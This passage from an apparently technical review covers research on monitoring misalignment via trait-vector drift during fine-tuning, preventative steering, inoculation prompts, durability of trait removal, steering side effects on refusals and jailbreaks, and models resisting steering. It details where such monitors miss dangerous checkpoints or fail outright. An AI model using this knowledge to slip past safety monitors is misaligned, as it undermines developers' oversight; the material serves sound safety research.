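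The alarm also gives little advance warning. Of the 24 runs in which the model became dangerous, the alarm went off before the behavioural change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and late in four. Its main use is to save money, since a developer can wait for an alarm before running the expensive behavioural test. The five false alarms were also fairly harmless, because they all came from runs that became dangerous later.

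The three held-out datasets were a weaker test of the monitor than they appear. One of them, lists of numbers with sinister associations, did not misalign any of the models. The other two, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, resemble the bad medical advice used for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of the calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints trained on it in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

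A later experiment suggests that the monitor needs examples of severe misalignment more than examples on the same subject as the run being monitored. With all three advice datasets removed from the calibration, the monitor missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Adding a dataset about reckless behaviour in extreme sports reduced this to 7.6%. A developer therefore has to misalign a model on purpose, probably in several ways, before relying on the monitor.

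### Harmless and harmful training in nearly the same direction

Nghiem and colleagues compared the final drift vectors from the 48 calibration runs and found that a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation among them. Moving along it means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, so it looks like a direction for misalignment.

But harmless training moved Llama and Gemma in nearly the same direction. Drift from almost every dataset had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with this shared direction. Training on school maths could not be distinguished by direction from training on bad medical advice, and the two differed mainly in how far they moved the model. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless training also produced smaller shifts, but in a somewhat different direction.

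Part of the shared direction comes from the choice of traits, because the seven trait directions overlap. For instance, harmlessness and honesty point partly the same way, and both point partly away from power-seeking. When the researchers replaced the real shifts with random ones of the same size, a single direction still accounted for about 54% of the variation. Overlap is not the full explanation, because the real figure is well above 54% and one direction also dominated in the raw activations.

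It is more plausible that any narrow fine-tuning weakens Llama's usual manner as an assistant, and that these directions measure the loss, than that learning school maths makes Llama less harmless. That would fit OpenAI's finding that training on bad advice weakened a latent for the ordinary assistant, although nobody tested the connection here. Whatever the cause, a shift along these directions is not enough to show that a model's values have changed, and a developer who projected out the shift whenever it appeared would also alter harmless updates.

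The size of the shift is not enough either. Two Llama models had moved almost equally far along the shared direction, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. The random forest could distinguish them because their profiles across the seven traits differed.

To check that the monitor responded to harmful content and not just to training in general, Nghiem and colleagues ran a matched control. They took 1,000 prompts from the extreme-sports data and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each. They trained every model separately on the original reckless answers and on the safety-conscious ones. After training on the reckless answers, 7.4% to 26.4% of test answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the safety-conscious ones.

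Training on the careful answers still moved Llama 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only about a fifth as high (3.4% compared with 16.3%). Across all checkpoints in this experiment, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous ones and gave false alarms at two of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. The monitor can therefore distinguish harmful training from a close harmless equivalent, though it is less reliable when a model only just counts as dangerous.

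### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The results above come from short LoRA runs that started from an ordinary assistant. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, produced drift in nearly the same directions, but the drift reached its final size within about 10 steps instead of 60. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well by danger, so the problem was mostly its alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but that value came from the test results, which a developer would not have.

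Longer training causes the opposite problem, false alarms, because harmless drift accumulates. In runs of 626 steps on ordinary instruction data, an alarm based only on distance along the shared direction gave false alarms at about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that uses the distance, the number of steps and the distance per step, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. The classifier caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice, and its highest false alarm rate was 2.8%, in Gemma.

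This version works within narrow limits. It flags a checkpoint when the estimated probability of danger exceeds 50%. A cut-off of 60% would have missed 26% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama, and a cut-off of 40% would have flagged a quarter of the safe ones in Qwen. When a similar classifier was given the seven trait readings instead of the single distance, it flagged 95% of Llama's safe checkpoints. The version that works for long runs therefore doesn't use the full trait profile that distinguished harmful from harmless training in short runs.

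The monitor can fail completely on a new model. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models worked well on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, but missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen2.5-14B. Calibrating it on Qwen2.5-14B reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

The most serious failure for continual training was that the monitor never went off for models that were already misaligned when the run began. Recalibrating it did not help much, even when the researchers also changed the misalignment rate at which a checkpoint counted as dangerous. With that threshold at 10%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint. At 22%, it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 10% of the others. A series of updates could easily lead to this situation, because each update starts from the model the previous one produced. If the monitor misses a change during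 one update, it may also miss it during the next.

### Whether old trait directions stay valid

Further training could change what a trait direction measures as well as the trait itself. Nghiem and colleagues extracted their directions once, before training, and used them for a single fine-tuning run. A developer who updates a model many times would have to decide whether to keep the original directions or extract new ones.

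The most encouraging evidence comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who could steer the finished OLMo-3 assistant with vectors from early pretraining. The vectors changed direction mostly early on, and each checkpoint's vector was similar to the next one's.

The effect of a given vector did change, though. Vectors from the pretrained model had a stronger effect on evil, sycophancy and humour after supervised fine-tuning than before it. Their effect on evil and sycophancy dropped only at the next stage, when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The change was clearer in a second open model, Apertus-8B. "Evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its finished assistant, while early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Whether an old vector still works therefore depends on the trait, and evil, the one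 that failed here, is the trait safety training is most likely to target.

The content of a trait can shift too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a judge model sort the "evil" answers used to extract each vector by type. The share involving sadism (harm for its own sake) grew early in pretraining, while harm in the name of an ideal stayed rare. Vectors with the same name from different checkpoints may therefore represent slightly different behaviour.

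Steering is also an easier test than measurement. Suppose an old vector v has an overlap of 0.3 with the current trait direction u, about the same as between the earliest and latest OLMo vectors, so that

v = 0.3u + 0.95w,

where w is some other direction at right angles to u. Adding enough of v to an activation still adds some of u, which may be enough to bring out the trait. But if training moves the model by 10 along u, the old vector gives a reading of only 3. If training moves it by 10 along w, which has nothing to do with the trait, the reading is about 9.5. A vector can pass the steering test and still be a poor monitor.

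An "evil" vector used by Zeng and colleagues also worked in more than one version of a model. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples for the vector, they took it from a public variant fine-tuned to put completing a task above honesty and consent. The variant's answers to the evil prompts had an average evil score of 55.6, compared with 3.8 for the contrasting prompts. Adding the vector to the original model raised its average evil score as high as 61.6. The standard deviation was 44, so some answers were extremely evil and others hardly at all.

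This suggests a way to monitor a trait that a well-trained model refuses to demonstrate. However, Zeng and colleagues did not compare the vector with random ones of the same length, and they did not settle whether their map of which traits a model shows, hides or resists would still hold after fine-tuning. They tested the vector's effect on behaviour but not whether it could track the trait through training.

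Even a small change in the extracted directions can make a monitor miss more dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to reword all 70 of their system prompts, then extracted the directions again from the same models. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the old ones. The monitor ranked checkpoints by danger almost as well as before, but at the original threshold it missed 8.8% of the dangerous ones instead of 1.8%. A developer who extracts new directions after an update should therefore expect to recalibrate the threshold, which requires more deliberately misaligned training runs.

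### Whether a removal survives later training

Removing a trait after one update achieves little if the next update brings it back. Rao and colleagues tested whether this happens by training a model on harmful financial advice, then sound advice, then harmful advice again. At first, the second round of harmful advice did not bring the misalignment back, so the sound advice seemed to have made the model resistant.

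The sound answers were longer than the harmful ones, which largely explains why sound advice realigned the model so quickly and why a second round of harmful advice then seemed to have no effect. Once Rao and colleagues had matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Training on sound advice first did not prevent misalignment either, though the lengths still differed in that run.

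They also looked for a sign of these reversals in the adapter's weights. They computed the cosine between v_{t+5} − v_t and v_{t−5} − v_t, where v_t is the weights at step t. The result is −1 if training moves in a straight line and approaches +1 if it doubles back. Turner and colleagues had seen a sharp turn at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues found a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

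This does not contradict the trait-monitoring results, which used activations and chosen directions. In the comparison by Nghiem and colleagues, the overall size of the adapter's weight change was also a poor signal and missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. But the repeated cycles are limited evidence about continual training, because they covered one model and three phases, with only eight test questions, and all the phases used the same kind of financial question.

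Research on factual edits offers more data, though only by analogy. Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular question, for instance that an engraver worked in Philadelphia rather than Paris. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited several older or smaller models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated material, mainly commonsense reasoning questions. They tested 254 configurations, varying the model, the editing method, the number of edits and the type of fine-tuning.

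Fine-tuning erased many of the edits, but the share lost varied widely. The editing method AlphaEdit had a 93% success rate for 1,000 edits to Llama 2, which fell to 50% after LoRA fine-tuning. Another method, MEMIT, had a 99% success rate for 1,000 edits to GPT-J, which barely changed after full fine-tuning. The average loss was about 16% of the original success rate for GPT-J and about 40% for Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL.

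AlphaEdit tries to avoid side effects by confining each edit to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this explains the method's weakness, since later training can overwrite those directions without increasing the training loss. If the same is true of values, the removals with the fewest side effects might also be the easiest for later training to undo.

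Freezing the edited layers during later training did not stop edits from being lost. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the other layers of Llama 2, the success rate of 100 edits fell from 96% to 72%. They report that training all the layers left it at 98%, but their main results for the same model, editing method and number of edits put it between 48% and 66%. This makes the comparison between freezing and full training doubtful, but the drop with frozen layers does not depend on it.

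Measurements of activations suggest why edits are fragile. An edit changed activations slightly, mostly from the edited layer onwards. Fine-tuning changed them much more at every layer, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's. Later training could therefore destroy an edit without reversing it. The original answer did not always return when an edit disappeared. After the edit about the engraver was lost, for example, the model said that he had worked in London.

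A fact is much narrower than a value, so the evidence about facts does not show how quickly a removed trait would return. That may also depend on how the developer dealt with the trait. Pruning weights or subtracting part of an update is a small change to a finished model, much like a factual edit, while preventative steering changes what the model learns. But Grant and colleagues' measurements suggest that similar data may later push a model trained with preventative steering towards evil more easily, so prevention isn't necessarily more durable.

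None of these studies follows a removed trait through a long series of realistic updates. Rao and colleagues come closest for values, with their three phases of financial advice. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary training data but examined only one round of fine-tuning after the edits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed a long, realistic training process without removing anything. A direct test would remove a trait after one update, continue with several ordinary updates for different skills, and measure the trait and the earlier skills after each one.

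## What else moves when a trait is removed (late 2025 to November 2026)

Even when a trait stays removed, removing it can do damage if other behaviour is lost too. Between late 2025 and November 2026, several groups measured what else changes when researchers steer a model or train it with an inoculation prompt. The most direct test of whether the model still learns the rest of its training data was a simple one involving capital letters.

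### Evil answers in capital letters

Grant and colleagues converted their dataset of evil answers to capitals, so that each example taught both a harmful trait and a harmless style. A selective method would block the trait but let the model learn the style. They measured the style as the share of letters in upper case, so they didn't need a judge model for it.

Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.9 for evil and wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. Preventative steering at a strength of 2 lowered the evil score to 37.5, but it also lowered the share of capitals to 50.8%. Inoculation with a set of three prompts lowered the evil score to 31.5 and the share of capitals to 54.8%.

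About half the capitals survived because Grant and colleagues chose the smallest set of prompts that preserved at least half of them, then the steering strength that came closest to it. Results across the full range of settings are therefore more informative than this one comparison. The table gives results on a second set of questions.

| Protection during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
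|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Weak steering was fairly selective. At a strength of 1, the evil score fell by about a third and the model still learned nearly all the capitals. Raising the strength from 1.5 to 3 lowered the evil score by another 27 points and the capitals score by 69. No setting of either method removed nearly all of the evil while keeping the style.

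The interference also worked in the other direction. Training with a single prompt that asked only for capitals, and never mentioned evil, produced 18% of the evil score that unprotected training produced. Training with a set of three such prompts produced 80%.

How selective inoculation appeared depended on details of the training. With three evil prompts, the model had learned only 9% of the usual capitals after one pass through the data and 51% after three passes. Computing the loss on the answers alone, rather than on all the text, raised the share of capitals from 54.8% to 75.1%. This helps explain why Tan and colleagues had found inoculation so selective when they trained a model on Spanish answers in capitals. With Tan and colleagues' training recipe and translated answers, Grant and colleagues' model kept 98% of the capitals while a prompt suppressed the Spanish, compared with 58%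 when the model had written the answers itself.

The trade-off was much milder in some other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one inoculation prompt lowered the evil score from 93.4 to 2.5 and left 83% of letters in capitals. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the unwanted trait was writing in capitals and the harmless one was writing in Spanish. Steering at a strength of 1 blocked the capitals almost completely and left the Spanish score at 95.1, whereas inoculation blocked both traits with every number of prompts tried. A developer therefore can't assume that the side effects measured in one experiment will be the same in the next update.

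Capitals are also an imperfect stand-in for a skill, since they appear in every word of every answer. In Chen and Arditi's experiment, most of the new facts survived preventative steering, so useful knowledge can survive better than this style did.

### An audit of refusals

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues published an audit of how preventative steering affects a model's readiness to help with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, applying preventative steering at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. They tested the resulting models on three safety benchmarks: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe requests from XSTest.

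Steering against hallucination had little effect on hallucination, which started above 96% in every model, but a large effect on safety.

| Model | HarmBench attacks that succeeded, no steering | At strength 3 | Hallucination at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the safety improvement had appeared by a strength of 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. StrongREJECT scores followed the same trend, but on XSTest the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe requests at strengths where the other benchmarks were close to zero.

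Much of the improvement may have come from preventing damage by the training data. Without steering, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 72% of the time after training on hallucination data and 20% after training on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals. The models may have learned from this data to answer every request, and the added vector may have supplied that habit so that training did not build it into the weights. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

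Tang and colleagues measured attack success only in fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether steering returned refusals to their original level or pushed them above it. They also didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which an overcautious model might refuse too.

Steering against sycophancy reduced the trait more in two of the three models, but the safety results conflicted. In Llama, successful HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench attack success rate was 48% both before and after steering. Its StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and its XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Someone who ran only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or neither.

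Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. This matters little for a fall from 72.3% to 4.4%, but a rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could easily be noise. General knowledge barely changed in any of these experiments. For each combination of model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across all steering strengths.

### Side effects of steering a finished model

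Researchers know more about the side effects of inference-time steering, because they can test a new direction without training anything. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and measured the effects on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

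About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse and many other behaviours changed along with that. The effect of steering one behaviour on another often differed from the effect in the other direction. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

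The overlap between two directions can't predict such a pair, because v·w is the same in either order. The overlap also describes only the layer where the researcher adds the vector, and later layers can transform the change before it affects behaviour. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative similarity measure explained 23%.

Evidence conflicts on whether overlap at least predicts the effect on refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards behaviours such as sycophancy and openness, then tried simple jailbreaks. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the models, overlap with a direction for refusal explained at least 85% of the differences between vectors. Removing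 the overlapping part of a vector also reduced its effect on safety.

Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that vectors closer to the refusal direction did not increase refusals more. The two studies shared only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested different behaviours with different prompts. The 85% figure also comes from the jailbreak that gave Li and colleagues their clearest results. A small overlap with the refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that a vector is safe to use.

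Steering a model away from mistaken refusals can also weaken its justified ones. Goyal and Daumé tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) by steering models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. One of their five methods first made the direction for mistaken refusals orthogonal to the direction for justified ones. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama, this method raised compliance with the harmless requests from 84% to 93%, while MMLU accuracy fell by one point and the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.94. The drop in safety was much larger when a jailbreak preceded the harmful requests, with the score falling from 0.55 to 0.30. All five methods lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four models tested, even though each included a safeguard for justified refusals.

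Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked beyond refusals, using 17 datasets and five steering methods. They summarised the side effects of each intervention as

√[(1/n) Σ (y_d,steered − y_d)²],

where y_d is the original score on dataset d and the sum covers the n datasets that the intervention did not target. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 10 points, the result is 5. Improvements count as much as losses.

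Reasoning was the most stable category, with side effects below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattery and keeping users talking, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Side effects in these categories exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and were around 5% in the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Adding the vector only on prompts that resembled the target usually reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. In one such test, steering Llama against contradicting a supplied text made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

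### Models that resist or correct steering

Steering can also fail because the model recovers from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models everyday questions while steering them towards unrelated subjects. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while still being steered. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Unsteered models never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it strayed raised its rate to 14.8%.

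Models seem to restart in large part because they detect the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. They can't tell whether size explains the difference between models, because the largest one also differs from the others in its design or training.

An informal test also suggests this. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara (a kind of falcon) is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author used a simple vector and very few questions, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. If so, the result would be weak evidence about character traits. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern for safety, with steering changing the success of jailbreaks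 more in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones.

Detecting a steering vector doesn't enable a model to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone was steering them. The best model detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. Yet on a factual test, the models were easier to steer into wrong answers after fine-tuning than before.

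### What applies to steering during training

Preventative steering adds a vector only during training, so the finished model has no added vector to detect or resist. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts answers from the dataset instead of generating its own, so it can't break off an answer and start again. It could do so in reinforcement learning, but none of these studies tested resistance there.

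The audit by Tang and colleagues shows that the link between trait vectors and refusals applies to training. The asymmetry also applies to training, at least for the pair of traits that Grant and colleagues tried. Their evil vector protected against sycophancy better than their sycophancy vector protected against evil. The cosine between the two vectors could not have predicted this difference.

The side effects of preventative steering should be closer to those of subtracting the vector from a finished model than to those of adding it, so anyone predicting them from inference-time results has to reverse the sign. Even then the comparison is rough, because the effect of preventative steering also depends on what the data would otherwise teach, as the audit's hallucination results suggest.

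Ong et al. and Siu et al. steered only finished models, so it is still unknown whether preventative steering changes political answers, social behaviour or most of the 67 behaviours. The audit also doesn't show how steered models would respond to attacks adapted to them. This matters because Goyal and Daumé's models seemed safe until someone tried to jailbreak them.

### Why a stable MMLU score is not enough

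A stable MMLU score doesn't show that only the target trait changed, although a large drop is a reliable warning. MMLU mostly measures knowledge, so a model can become more flattering, more evasive or more willing to help with a crime and still choose the same answers. In Tang and colleagues' audit of Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell by 68 points while MMLU changed by no more than about two. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that this is typical, since reasoning scores changed least of everything they measured. Because the MMLU score is an average, it can also hide local damage. If a model forgot everything about a subject that made up 1% of the questions, its score would fall by at most one point.

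Adequate tests would compare at least three models: the original, the updated model without protection, and the updated model with it. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on the original, 70% after ordinary training and 4% after protected training. Protection then lowers the attack success rate by 66 percentage points compared with ordinary training. It also makes the model refuse more than the original did, which may or may not be welcome. A fourth model, trained with a random vector of the same length, would show how much of the change would occur with any similar disturbance.

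The tests would need to cover:

- The new skill, on examples the model has not seen, and something harmless that the same data taught, like the capitals.
- Behaviour close to the trait, including errors in both directions. For refusals, this means harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alike. For hallucination, it means questions the model can answer and questions it can't.
- A wide range of social, moral and political behaviour, in conversations where each has a chance to appear. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, from vague requests to angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions.
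- The same behaviour under jailbreaks and under prompts that resemble the training context, which can bring back a trait that seemed to be gone.

Researchers need more than one benchmark for important behaviours, since the audit's three benchmarks gave conflicting results on sycophancy steering in every model. If they test 66 behaviours besides the target at the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to change by chance, so they have to correct for the number of tests, as Ong and colleagues did. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show which effects are stable.

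Much of this takes little compute for small models. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model because they tested around 50 interventions. Checking one finished model with four answers to each of their 96 prompts would take 384 answers, plus about 26,000 scores if a judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours. Grant and colleagues' training runs on the evil data would also be quick to repeat, since each took about 15 minutes on one GPU.

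Repeated runs would cost far more for a large commercial model, so forecasts of side effects could help a developer decide what to test first. Using only the unsteered model, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of the cases their method flagged as major side effects. They predicted the effects of steering at inference time, so a developer would have to check whether the method works for steering during training before relying on it.
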